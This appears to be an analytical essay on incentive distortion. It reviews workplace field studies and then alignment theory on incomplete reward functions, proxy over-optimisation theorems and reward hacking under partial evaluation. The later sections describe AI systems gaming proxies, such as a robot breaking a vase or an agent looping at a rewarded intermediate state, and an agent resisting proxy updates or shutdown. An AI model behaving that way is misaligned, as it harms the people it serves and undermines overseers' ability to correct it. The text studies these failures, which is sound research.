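It is often hard to tell which explanation applies. The blogger Coverclock (2006) raised measurement dysfunction with managers at an organisation that ranked its employees against each other. All of them agreed that it was a risk but said it wasn't happening there. Employees may have hidden the damage, or the managers may have preferred not to look. An article in Communications of the ACM describes executives who reacted coldly to similar criticism of their metrics programme. They had invested heavily in the programme and were proud of it, but they also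 believed it had contributed to the company's technical success, and they sometimes introduced a measure to prompt improvement.

They may have been right. A partial measure is sometimes the best choice available, so its survival doesn't prove that anyone is confused or self-serving.

Some principals notice the harm and act on it. A senior manager at the airline that introduced the team delay told Austin and Gittell that there had been too many angry disagreements about whose fault a delay was. The arguments were visible every day, so headquarters did not need to wait until it lost passengers to change the measure.

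## What workplace studies found

Partial measures might survive because they usually do little harm, or because few employers look for the harm. To detect it, researchers need to record at least two dimensions of the same work, one rewarded and one not, and to know how people do that work when neither earns anything extra.

The unrewarded dimension is the hard one to study. If an employer keeps good records of quality, workers may take care because they expect trouble over bad work, even when no bonus depends on it. Ideally, the researcher can see the quality of each person's work, the employer can't, and the workers don't know that their work is being checked.

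Even a study like this can usually show only distortion. Suppose a bonus changes the rewarded dimension by Δq₁ and the unrewarded one by Δq₂, and that one more unit of each is worth v₁ and v₂ to the customer. The value of the work then changes by about

v₁Δq₁ + v₂Δq₂.

Researchers can often measure the two changes, but to show dysfunction they would also need v₁ and v₂ to tell whether the sum is negative, and few studies have these values. Even showing distortion takes some inference, because workers on flat pay may have been more careful than customers wanted, in which case a little less care would bring them closer to the best mix.

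### Factory workers and secret inspectors

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, came close to the ideal. Between 2009 and 2012 they ran nine sessions at five clock and electronics firms in Fujian, China. The 126 workers packed products or did other simple jobs, such as fitting parts into clocks. The factories counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5 per cent of the products, and didn't record who had made those. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked everything and recorded each worker's defects hour by hour.

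A session typically lasted three days. On the first day nothing changed. On the second, a randomly chosen half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, which was on average 24 per cent above normal output. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The two groups swapped on the third day.

Compared with the first day, hourly output rose by 9.4 per cent with the encouraging letter and by 25.6 per cent with the bonus. Defects, as a share of all the mistakes workers could have made, averaged 0.9 per cent on the first day, 1.2 per cent with the letter and 1.6 per cent with the bonus.

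Workers took less care under the bonus, which rewarded only speed. After adjusting for differences between workers, Hong and colleagues estimate that the bonus raised the defect rate by 72 per cent compared with the letter. That figure needs some caution because about a quarter of the hourly records had no defects, so the researchers had to add a tiny amount to every rate before taking logarithms. The plain averages imply a rise of about a third.

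The study didn't measure the harm done by defects, but a rough calculation shows how harmful they would have to be for the bonus to cause dysfunction. If each product gives the worker one chance to make a mistake, and the worker normally makes 100 products an hour, the worker makes 109.4 products and 1.3 mistakes an hour with the letter, and 125.6 products and 2.0 mistakes with the bonus. The bonus adds about 16 products and 0.7 mistakes, so customers are worse off only if one mistake does more harm than 23 products do good. If each product offers five chances to make a mistake, the figure drops to about 5. A crooked label on a clock doesn't do that much harm, though a fault in an alarm might.

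An employer might object more to the cost. The bonus was about 40 per cent of base pay and raised output 16 per cent above what workers produced with the letter, so the labour cost of each product rose by roughly a fifth. The researchers set the bonus high on purpose to see how workers would respond, and did not ask whether it was profitable.

The averages also hide a large difference between factories. Three of the firms normally paid an hourly wage, and the other two paid mainly by the piece:

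| Usual pay | Output with the bonus | Output with the letter | Defect rate with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| hourly wage | up 50% | up 21% | up 97% |
| piece rate | up 5% | no significant change | no significant change |

Hong and colleagues suggest that the workers on piece rates were already producing nearly as much as they could, while those on hourly wages had a lot of effort to spare. This fits the role of spare effort in Austin's model.

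The second row doesn't show that piece rates are harmless to quality, because those factories already practised partial supervision and the experiment only strengthened it. If years of piece rates had made the workers careless, quality had already suffered before the experiment began. Comparing their defects with those of the hourly workers wouldn't settle the question either, because the two groups did different jobs.

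The letter raised output among workers on hourly wages by about a fifth, and Hong and colleagues found no significant rise in defects from it after adjusting for differences between workers. Austin hoped delegation could achieve this kind of result, and the letter cost almost nothing. However, the workers may have sped up because the letter made them feel watched, and the experiment followed them for only one day after they received it.

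### When workers think someone is watching

Several other studies found that paying for quantity did not harm quality. Hong and colleagues' review includes field experiments by Shearer (2004), by Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), and by Hossain and List (2012). Hossain and List's is the most useful comparison because they worked in one of the same Chinese factories but chose tasks where managers could see the quality of the work. A bonus for quantity did not make those workers trade quality for speed.

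The car-window company that switched to piece rates made its fitters redo any faulty installation at their own cost, so a bad job lost them money even though the piece rate depended only on quantity. In Austin's terms, this is closer to full than to partial supervision.

Chetty, Saez and Sandor (2014) paid referees for an economics journal to send in their reports on time. The reports arrived much sooner, and the referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before. But the same referees wrote slightly shorter reports to the papers' authors, who did not know their names.

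In *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, Al-Ubaydli and co-authors (2012) found higher-quality work under a piece rate than under a flat wage. Their workers were unsure whether anyone was monitoring quality. A piece rate may lead workers to think the employer intends to inspect the pieces, which gives them a reason to be careful as well as fast.

This explanation is a little too convenient, because whenever quality holds up, a defender of the theory can say that the workers must have thought someone was checking. It is more convincing where behaviour varied with visibility, as it did between the referees' two kinds of report and between the two sets of factory tasks. A study with rough measures of quality could also miss a modest decline.

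Goodwill may account for other cases. Kim and Slonim (2012) found that people doing data entry worked more accurately when paid a high flat wage, but didn't produce more. In an experiment by Hossain and Li (2014), workers on a generous piece rate improved the quality of their work even though they earned nothing extra for it. Internal motivation has a similar effect in Austin's model, but his agent wants to serve the customer, while these workers were responding to an employer's generosity. Hong and colleagues also point out that some of the studies they review used temporary workers, who may not behave like permanent staff.

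### When unrewarded work improves

If two tasks help each other, a reward for one can improve both. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in Kenya and India in which performance pay for teachers raised results on the rewarded measures without harming the others. A child who learns to read better for a rewarded test will probably also find an unrewarded science lesson easier. Fryer and Holden (2012) got a more mixed result when they paid students instead of teachers. Low achievers did worse in unrewarded areas, but high achievers didn't.

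*When the Going Gets Tough, Do the Incentivized Get Going?* (2026) describes a six-week experiment in live-chat customer service at a Fortune Global 100 firm. Staff handled several randomly assigned cases at once, some easy and some difficult, and the firm offered a bonus for resolving those it classed as difficult. The table shows how the bonus changed customers' satisfaction and how often they came back with the same problem.

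| Cases | Bonus available | Customer satisfaction | Customers returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| all difficult cases | yes | up 5.8% | down 3% |
| the most difficult of these | yes | down 24.3% | up 1.1% |
| easy cases | no | up 8.5% | down 6.7% |

Service on the easy cases improved, although a simple multitask model would predict that it would get worse. Within the rewarded category, staff concentrated on cases where a bonus seemed within reach and neglected the rest. More capable staff and those with heavier workloads did this more. This resembles the creaming at the employment office. Giving up on cases where a bonus seemed out of reach may also have left staff more time for everything else, including easy cases that they wanted to finish quickly.

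This study comes closer than most to measuring value, because customers rated both the difficult and the easy cases. Average satisfaction rose for the easy cases and for the difficult ones as a whole, so customers were better served on average, whatever the mix of the two. The bonus distorted the work but did not cause dysfunction, unless customers with very hard problems matter much more to the firm than other customers.

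### Doctors in Quebec and England

Doctors in Quebec had traditionally earned a fee for each service and nothing for teaching or administration. In 1999 the government let them choose a mixed system, with a fixed daily payment and a smaller fee for each service. Dumont, Fortin and colleagues (2008), in *Physicians' multitasking and incentives*, combined surveys with administrative records to see what changed.

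Doctors who switched spent 3.81 per cent longer on each service, or about 46 seconds more on a 20-minute appointment. Their time on teaching and administration rose by 7.9 per cent. Both changes suggest that full fees had encouraged doctors to focus on the number of services they provided. But longer appointments aren't necessarily better, and the figures don't show whether patients gained more from the extra time than they lost from any reduction in services.

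The scheme was also optional, so doctors who already wanted to slow down or teach more had more reason to join. Dumont and colleagues followed the same doctors over several years, which helps separate the effect of the pay system from lasting differences between doctors. This helps less if a doctor switched because their plans had changed.

In 2004, Britain made up to a quarter of family doctors' income depend on targets in the Quality and Outcomes Framework. The framework had 76 clinical indicators and 70 others, partly to stop doctors from concentrating on too few activities, but it still left out much of their work.

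Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. They chose 42 activities, 23 of which earned money, and projected how each would have developed if the trend from 2000 to 2003 had continued. The table shows the gap between the actual rates and the projected ones, in percentage points:

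| Activity | Rewarded | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| measuring, such as taking blood pressure | yes | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| measuring | no | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| prescribing | yes | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| prescribing | no | −0.9 | −1.7 |

The two small first-year changes in unrewarded activities were not statistically significant, but by the third year both unrewarded groups were significantly below their trends. If all kinds of measurement were equally valuable and applied to equally many patients, the third-year loss of 5.6 points would outweigh the gain of 3.9, which would look like dysfunction. But nobody has shown that the activities are equally valuable, and the patients who gained were not the ones who lost.

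The gap also depends heavily on the projection. Before the scheme, the share of patients with high blood pressure whose practice had recorded their blood sugar rose from 25 to 46 per cent in two years. If that trend had continued, the share would have reached 91 per cent by the scheme's third year. It actually reached 78 per cent, a great improvement that counts as a shortfall against the projection.

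Six of the 23 rewarded activities also fell significantly below their projections. Doctors had no reason to neglect these in favour of rewarded work, so part of the shortfall in unrewarded activities may be the usual slowing as a rate approaches its ceiling. Doran and colleagues tested their method by predicting the last year before the scheme from the two years before that, and the errors were small. But a forecast four years ahead is less reliable, and the scheme began everywhere at once, so there were no practices without it for comparison.

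Some of the first-year gains may have come from better record-keeping. The largest increases were mostly in recording whether patients smoked, which is easy to do and which only the practice checked. The practices may have started asking more patients, or merely writing down the answers.

Most practices passed the level above which improvement earned no further bonus, usually in the first year. The rewarded activities then levelled off, as the model predicts for a capped bonus. According to Doran and colleagues, they might instead have levelled off because practices had reached the highest practical rates.

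### Teachers in Pakistan

Andrabi and Brown (2025), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity*, ran a randomised trial in 234 private schools in Pakistan. It tested the neglect that opponents of test-based pay had long feared, and it included schools where pay did not depend on performance. For the 2018 calendar year, each school used one of three rules for raises:

- every teacher received 5 per cent;
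- teachers received between 0 and 10 per cent, depending on how much their students' test results improved compared with those of other teachers at the school;
- teachers received between 0 and 10 per cent, depending on how their manager rated them compared with those colleagues.

The researchers then tested the students themselves, surveyed them about such things as curiosity and love of learning, and recorded 6,800 hours of lessons.

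Both kinds of performance pay raised test scores by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with the flat raise, a modest gain relative to how widely students' results vary. The gain also appeared on questions from earlier grades and from international tests, which teachers could not have expected, so the students had probably learned something rather than memorised answers.

The two groups of students differed more on outcomes other than test scores. On the combined survey of attitudes and social skills, students whose teachers earned test-based raises scored 0.05 standard deviations lower than those whose teachers' raises depended on a manager's rating. They also reported less love of learning and were more likely to want to change schools.

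Classroom observations suggest how this could have happened. Teachers with test-based raises lectured more, and observers saw more shouting and punishment. Test preparation rose from 0.14 to 0.76 minutes in a 20-minute observation, which was still less than 4 per cent of the time. Teaching did not worsen in this way among teachers rated by managers, who also came to work about six more days in the year than those with the flat raise.

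This is clear evidence of distortion but not of dysfunction. The combined survey score was slightly lower under test-based pay than under the flat raise, but the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the 0.05 gap came from a small gain under managers' ratings, so the estimated loss from test-based pay is less than 0.05. The test gain was 0.09, so a school would have to value the survey score almost twice as highly as the test score before test-based pay did more harm than good. Some parents might well value it that highly, particularly if their child wanted to leave.

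Managers' ratings had no detectable effect on test scores in the fifth of schools where teachers thought their managers judged colleagues least accurately. Andrabi and Brown also report, from a companion study by Brown, that managers rated men 10 per cent higher than women for comparable work when raises depended on the ratings, but not when the ratings were only for feedback.

### Comparing no, partial and full supervision

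The three pay rules in Pakistan roughly resemble Austin's three arrangements. Test-based pay is partial supervision. The flat raise is close to no supervision, but managers still set criteria for the teachers who received it and told them how they were doing, which is closer to informational measurement.

Managers' ratings are the hardest to classify in Austin's model. Each manager listed between four and ten criteria and could consider anything else they thought important, so the ratings covered much more of the job than a test did. But they were not full supervision, because a manager who sees a teacher's lessons a few times a year cannot know how much effort the teacher put into every critical dimension. The trial suggests that broad, imperfect judgement can do less damage than a precise measure of one part of the job, at least where managers know the work well. Managers in these schools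 observed lessons about twice as often as American principals do.

Kachelmeier, Reichert and Williamson (2008) found contrasting evidence in a laboratory study, *Measuring and Motivating Quantity, Creativity, or Both*. They asked participants to design rebus puzzles, in which pictures and letters stand for words, and paid some for the number of puzzles, some for creativity, and some for the two combined. Participants paid for the combined measure scored lower on it than those paid for quantity alone.

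Austin's model assumes that the agent can deliver whatever mix of work the principal asks for, but people can't choose to have better ideas in the way they can choose to make more puzzles. If good ideas come partly from making many puzzles, pay for quantity also encourages creativity, and people who wait for a clever idea may end up with fewer puzzles and less creative ones. Rewarding every dimension of the work then doesn't guarantee better results than rewarding only one.

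None of these studies compares no, partial and full supervision by the value of the work to customers. The Chinese study compared no bonus with a partial bonus, and the puzzle study compared partial with full pay. Combining their results would not provide the missing comparison, because factory workers and people in a laboratory may differ in how much effort they have to spare and how much they care about the result.

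## Theorems about rewards that leave something out

Employers reward part of a job because they cannot specify and measure all of it. AI developers have the same difficulty when they write a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each of a system's possible actions or outcomes. Since 2018, researchers have drawn on the economics of contracts to explain this difficulty, and have tried to prove when an incomplete reward does harm.

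### Why rewards are incomplete

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compared reward functions with contracts between people. A contract is incomplete if it doesn't settle what each side should do in every circumstance, and nearly all contracts are incomplete. The people drafting one can't think of everything, and thinking harder costs money. A court may be unable to verify some of what matters. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to learn more and renegotiate later.

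Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. Designers overlook some circumstances and decide that covering others isn't worth the engineering. For some goals, nobody yet knows how to write a reward that a system can learn from. Designers may also plan to revise the reward after seeing what the system does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should look for the best incomplete reward instead of treating each gap as an accident.

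Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate the problem with a robot that earns a reward for every box it carries across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. A person hired on the same terms would walk round the vase, because law, custom, and the prospect of guilt or dismissal fill in what the contract leaves out. They suspect that AI systems will also need some way to draw on norms from outside the reward.

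Unlike an employee, who has their own interests, an AI system in principle shares its designer's goal. But if the reward differs from what the designer values, a system trained on it can earn a high reward at the designer's expense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore apply Holmström and Milgrom's lesson about teachers to AI systems, though they argue by analogy and don't prove that it holds. It is easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly and hard to reward it for accommodating other drivers, so a designer may do better with a weaker reward for speed.

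### Leaving out two attributes of four

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which a person cares about L attributes of the world, which correspond to Austin's dimensions, and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy reward that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The robot changes the world gradually, by any feasible route, and in the long run makes the proxy reward as high as possible.

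Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, while well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer rewards only revenue and engagement.

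Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. The table shows one route the system could take.

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 18.8 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.7, 3.7) | 12 | 19.5 |
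| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete proxy helps at first because the neglected attributes start above their optimal levels. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value added by spending one more unit of resources on it. In this example the sensitivity is 1/(2s), where s is the current amount of the attribute. At the start it is 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so moving resources to the rewarded pair adds value. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, and any further move loses value.

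Over-optimisation, which means pushing the proxy past the point where doing so increases the value wanted, therefore begins at a proxy reward of 10. Dysfunction, where the system is worse than at the start, begins only once the proxy reaches 14. Value then falls by almost 2 units over the last 0.14 of proxy reward. A designer who had watched the proxy rise from 2 to 14 would have had no reason to expect this drop.

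### What the two theorems prove

Under Theorem 1, if the proxy is continuous and increases with each attribute it includes, and if the world settles into a final state, the robot drives every attribute left out of the proxy to its minimum.

To prove this, suppose the world had settled into a final state with well-being still above its floor. The robot could then lower well-being slightly and use the freed resources to raise revenue. That would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

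Reaching the floor isn't necessarily harmful. If a regulation kept diversity and well-being at 4 or above, the system would end at about (5.8, 5.8, 4, 4), which is worth 19.7, much more than the starting point.

Theorem 2 gives the conditions for unlimited harm. Choose any level of value u, however low. Optimising the incomplete proxy will eventually bring the true value down to u or lower if two conditions hold:

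- For every level of value, the set of feasible states worth at least that much is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one attribute left out of the proxy has a low enough floor. How low depends on u.

The set of feasible states worth at least u is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy reward. If the floor is low enough, the robot can move from that state to one with slightly less of a neglected attribute and slightly more of a rewarded one. This new state has a higher proxy reward than any state worth at least u. A robot that keeps pushing the proxy towards its maximum must therefore eventually reach states worth less than u and stay in them.

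Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse. If the compactness condition fails, some incomplete proxy can rise as far as possible along some route while the true value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

In the recommendation example with floors at zero, the loss is bounded because the value cannot be negative, and the system ends at 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that their example meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but its sum-of-squares limit doesn't quite fit them. Their model requires that having less of an attribute always frees resources, but under the squared limit a well-being of −7 uses as many resources as a well-being of 7.

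The example fits if well-being can become negative, as it might on a platform where users harass one another, and each unit below zero frees one unit of the budget of 100. If the floor for well-being is −28, the system ends at (8, 8, 0, −28), which has a total value of −12. If the floor is −100, it ends at (10, 10, 0, −100), which has a total value of −80. Revenue and engagement gain less and less from the freed resources, while each lost unit of well-being lowers the total value by the same amount. Whether the damage is slight or enormous therefore depends only on the floor, which someone has to determine for real attributes.

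The theorems also depend on the robot pushing the proxy to its limit. If training stopped at a proxy reward of 12 in the table, the designer would still be 3.5 better off than at the start. Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, welcomed the paper as a formalisation of several important ideas, but in the same issue expressed doubts about explaining AI risk through systems that maximise the wrong reward, and guessed that this was a minority view.

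### A proxy that includes everything

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that ignore some attributes. Neth (2026) objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that a proxy can also respond to every attribute but be cruder than the true value. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) take up this objection in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* and study proxies that rise with each attribute but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates.

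When the set of feasible states is bounded, such a proxy can lead only to states where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. Cross and colleagues prove that each of these states, including the one people like least, is the result of some proxy of this kind. For example, a system that runs a restaurant might count both meals served and customers' satisfaction, yet sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

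In the recommendation example, suppose the designer rewards all four attributes but gives revenue ten times the weight of each of the others. With floors at zero, the system ends at about (9.9, 1, 1, 1), which is worth 12.8. The proxy that left out diversity and well-being ended at 14.1. Rewarding every attribute at these rates is therefore worse than leaving out two of them, just as paying an interviewer for every activity at the wrong rates could be worse than paying a flat wage.

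Cross and colleagues prove that harmful proxies exist, but acknowledge that they have not shown that training is likely to produce one. They add that estimating the likelihood would require assumptions about which proxies training tends to produce.

### Leaving things alone, and updating the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute that the proxy leaves out. If the proxy values the remaining attributes as the person does, every gain in the proxy is then a gain in true value.

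This removes the danger but may also remove the benefit. From (1, 1, 7, 7), a system that has to leave diversity and well-being at 7 has no spare resources, and the rest are already divided between revenue and engagement as well as they can be, so it can't raise the value above 16. The rule is also hard to follow in practice, because a robot can't easily avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has written down.

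The other remedy is for the person to check the state of the world at regular intervals and then update the proxy or switch the robot off. This works only if the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces a neglected attribute only as much as needed for the gain in the proxy. A wasteful robot could destroy much well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the person could react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the safest choice with such a robot is to switch it off immediately.

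With an efficient robot, the person should reward the J attributes with the highest sensitivity at the time. In the example, these are revenue and engagement. Rewarding them improves the world until it reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), where the person should stop the robot. The robot must not change the world too quickly for the person to keep up, or prevent the person from changing the proxy.

Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. At each step, the person includes the most and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy and has the robot keep the others unchanged. The robot could first trade diversity for revenue, moving from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (5, 1, 5, 7), worth 18, and then trade well-being for engagement to reach (5, 5, 5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure leads to the best feasible outcome if each attribute brings diminishing returns of a suitable kind.

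Updating the proxy requires someone who can see all four attributes and knows how much each one matters. But the designer left well-being out of the reward because it was hard to measure, and a designer who can't tell that well-being has dropped from 5 to 1 won't know when to intervene. Updating the proxy is more promising for things people recognise on sight but could not have listed in advance, like the vase.

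In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give another reason not to fix a reward permanently. They calculate the minimum information about people's preferences that a fixed reward must contain for a highly capable agent to optimise it safely. This minimum grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case that outcome is unattainable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest it might be millions or billions of terabytes.

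That figure should not be taken literally, because the proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the value of any other. People's preferences are much more regular than that. An electricity company that dislikes blackouts in January will also dislike them in June, and a reward can include this without listing every blackout. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy leave open whether continual updating would prevent catastrophe.

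### Dividing a fixed budget of effort

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model the AI system more as Austin modelled an employee. The system divides a fixed budget of effort, such as computing time, among N qualities of its work. Effort eᵢ produces an amount gᵢ(eᵢ) of quality i, with diminishing returns. The designer values the total at

w₁g₁(e₁) + w₂g₂(e₂) + ... + w_N g_N(e_N),

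where each w is a positive weight. An evaluation covers K of these qualities, where K is less than N, and rewards each covered quality at a rate rᵢ. The system behaves as if it were maximising the same sum with different weights, which Wang and Huang call effective weights:

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that the evaluation covers;
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that it doesn't cover.

The parameter λ measures, from 0 to 1, how far the system's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the designer's aims. At λ = 0 the system would do exactly what the designer wants, and at λ = 1 it would ignore everything outside the evaluation. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation.

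Suppose two qualities each have a weight of 1, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation covers only one of them, at a rate of 1, and λ is 1/2, so the effective weights are 1 and 1/2. Because of the square roots, effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight. The system therefore splits its effort 80 to 20 instead of 50 to 50, and the work loses about 5 per cent of its value.

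Proposition 1 generalises this. A quality outside the evaluation never gets more effort than it would under the best division of the budget. If every quality gets some effort under both the actual and the best division, the uncovered quality gets less than it would under the best one, and the work as a whole is worth less. The proof uses the ratio of each quality's effective weight to its true weight, which is 1 − λ for every uncovered quality and higher for every covered one. Since the budget is fixed, the qualities with the lowest ratio must lose effort to the others.

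### Why Austin's employer measures at all

These effective weights are much like the motives of Austin's interviewer under partial supervision. Wang and Huang's result matches the case where the interviewer has no effort to spare, so any bonus for interviewing alone makes the work worse.

Austin's employer measures work to get extra effort, which can be worth some distortion. Wang and Huang's system always uses its whole budget, so evaluating it brings no extra effort. Their assumptions imply that a designer who can't evaluate everything should set every reward to zero, because the effective weights then become (1 − λ)wᵢ, which are proportional to the true weights, and the system divides its budget in the best way.

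No developer would draw that conclusion, because a language model that has only learned to continue text doesn't yet reliably share the developer's aims. Developers train on rewards partly to instil those aims. Wang and Huang take the result of that training, the term (1 − λ)wᵢ, as given and count only the damage that the evaluation does. A fairer test of whether a reward model causes dysfunction would compare the system before and after it was trained on the rewards. Proposition 1 instead compares the trained system with an ideal one and shows that it falls short, which is distortion.

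The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model doesn't share the person's aims at all. But the world may start in a poor state, so an incomplete reward can still improve it a lot before doing harm.

### Does the problem grow with more tools?

Many AI systems can now use tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment service. Wang and Huang argue that each tool adds at least one new quality to check, and that pairs of tools add more. For example, a system might search correctly and pay correctly but pay the wrong company because it misread the search result. If a fraction α of all pairs interact, T tools produce at least

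T + αT(T − 1)/2

qualities. Adding a tool may take little work, but testing it together with every existing tool takes more work each time. If the budget for evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities that the evaluation covers falls towards zero.

The counting is sound if the assumption about pairs is right, but Wang and Huang's model doesn't support their further conclusion that the distortion grows without bound. The table applies the model to a developer who covers five qualities for each tool. Its assumptions are that every pair interacts, all the qualities are equally valuable with square-root production, each covered quality earns a reward equal to its true weight, and λ is 1/2.

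| Tools | Qualities | Share covered | Value, compared with the best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 91% | 98.9% |
| 20 | 210 | 48% | 94.7% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 10% | 96.5% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1% | 99.5% |

As the evaluation covers more of the qualities, the loss first grows and then shrinks. An evaluation that covers only a tiny share of them can pull only a little effort away from the rest. The loss is largest, at 5.7 per cent, when the evaluation covers a third of the qualities. This is a small version of Austin's comparison, since covering part of the work gives a worse result here than covering all or none of it.

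The table doesn't show that a system with a thousand tools would be safe. A developer might reward the few covered qualities much more strongly, which would draw more effort to them, and a system that gives little weight to the developer's aims would have little reason to work on the rest. But a falling share of covered qualities doesn't by itself imply growing harm. The share also counts each quality equally, although paying the wrong company matters more than formatting the receipt badly.

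### Predicting which qualities will suffer

Wang and Huang hope that developers can predict distortion before they release a system. They divide each quality's effective weight by its true weight and call the result the distortion index, D. In Corollary 1(a), they state that a quality with a higher D gets more effort than one with a lower D if all the qualities have the same production function.

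A simple case contradicts this. Let the true weights be 1 and 0.2, with square-root production and λ = 1/2, and let the evaluation cover only the second quality, at a rate of 0.6. The effective weights are

- ½ × 1 = 0.5 for the first quality, so D is 0.5;
- ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.4 for the second, so D is 2.

The corollary predicts more effort on the second quality. But effort is proportional to the squared effective weights, 0.25 and 0.16, so the system puts about 61 per cent of its effort into the first and 39 per cent into the second. The proof mistakenly treats the true weights as all equal, an assumption under which the ranking does hold.

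The index still indicates how the evaluation changes the division of effort. The best division would give the first quality 96 per cent of the effort and the second only 4 per cent, so the evaluation has moved a great deal of effort towards the second, which has the higher D. A developer who read the index as a ranking of effort would wrongly expect the first quality to get less effort than the second. The actual problem is that the first gets about a third less effort than it should.

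Corollary 1(b) has a related flaw. It states that a covered quality gets too much effort whenever D is above 1. Suppose three qualities are equally valuable, with weights of 1, and the evaluation rewards the first at 1.2, the second at 9 and the third not at all. With λ = 1/2, the first quality has a D of 1.1, yet it gets under 5 per cent of the effort instead of a third, because nearly all the effort goes to the second. A developer therefore has to compare the qualities with one another rather than judge each from its own index.

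### One score can cover many qualities

Wang and Huang argue that a reward model that outputs a single number covers only one dimension, however complex it is inside, so K would be 1 in their notation. This is their reply to a developer who might answer the argument about tools by using one reward model to judge everything a system does from start to finish.

This confuses the number of scores with what the scores depend on. If a reward model's single number always equalled the true value of the work, a system that maximised it would divide its effort exactly as the designer wanted. In the recommendation example, the sum of all four attributes is one number, and maximising it leads to (5, 5, 5, 5).

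Wang and Huang point out that a system with one score can improve only in the direction that raises the score fastest, and that the score doesn't control movement in any other direction. But if the score equals the true value, the direction in which it rises fastest is the one the designer wants, and small movements at right angles to it don't change the value. The method they propose for finding the reward rates also assumes that one score can cover several qualities, because it calculates a rate for each quality from how a reward model's output changes with that quality.

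Conversely, a developer could use ten scores and cover very little. If all ten measured an answer's length, for example by counting its words, sentences or paragraphs, none would measure whether the answer was true.

A better test of coverage is to change one quality, keep the others the same, and see whether the reward changes. If an answer with an invented source scores as well as the same answer with a real one, the reward model doesn't cover whether sources are real. If the score does change, the developer still has to check that it changes by the right amount. A reward model with one output can therefore provide full supervision in Austin's sense, although no real reward model's score always equals the true value.

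When a single score drops from 8 to 6, a developer can't tell from the number whether the answer has become less accurate or merely less polite. Separate scores make such faults easier to find, but training still depends on how the developer combines them.

### Rewarding a step towards the goal

A reward can also do harm by including something extra. Suppose Alice dislikes the taste of vegetables but chooses them over ice cream to stay healthy. An assistant that concluded she loved vegetables would be mistaking a means for an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small mistake of this kind can ruin the result.

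Their example has three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, which is worth 0. From there it can try to reach a second state, the means, which lowers its reward by 1. From the means it can go on to the goal, which is worth a large amount M, and it then returns to the common state. It can also stay at the means indefinitely.

Suppose each attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in a hundred, and M is 200. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and brings a reward of 200 − 1 = 199, or about 1.95 per step. Now suppose the designer gives the means a reward of 5 instead of −1 to encourage progress, leaving the other rewards correct. Under the new reward, a full cycle brings 205, or about 2 per step, but staying at the means brings 5 per step. An agent that maximises this reward goes to the means and never leaves, so its true reward is −1 per step, the worst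 possible.

The reward for the goal was unchanged and forty times as large as the reward for the means, but the agent could collect the smaller reward at every step and the larger one only rarely. Any reward above about 2 for the means would have had the same effect. At the employment office, an interview was likewise a step towards a job, and an interviewer could hold another at any time.

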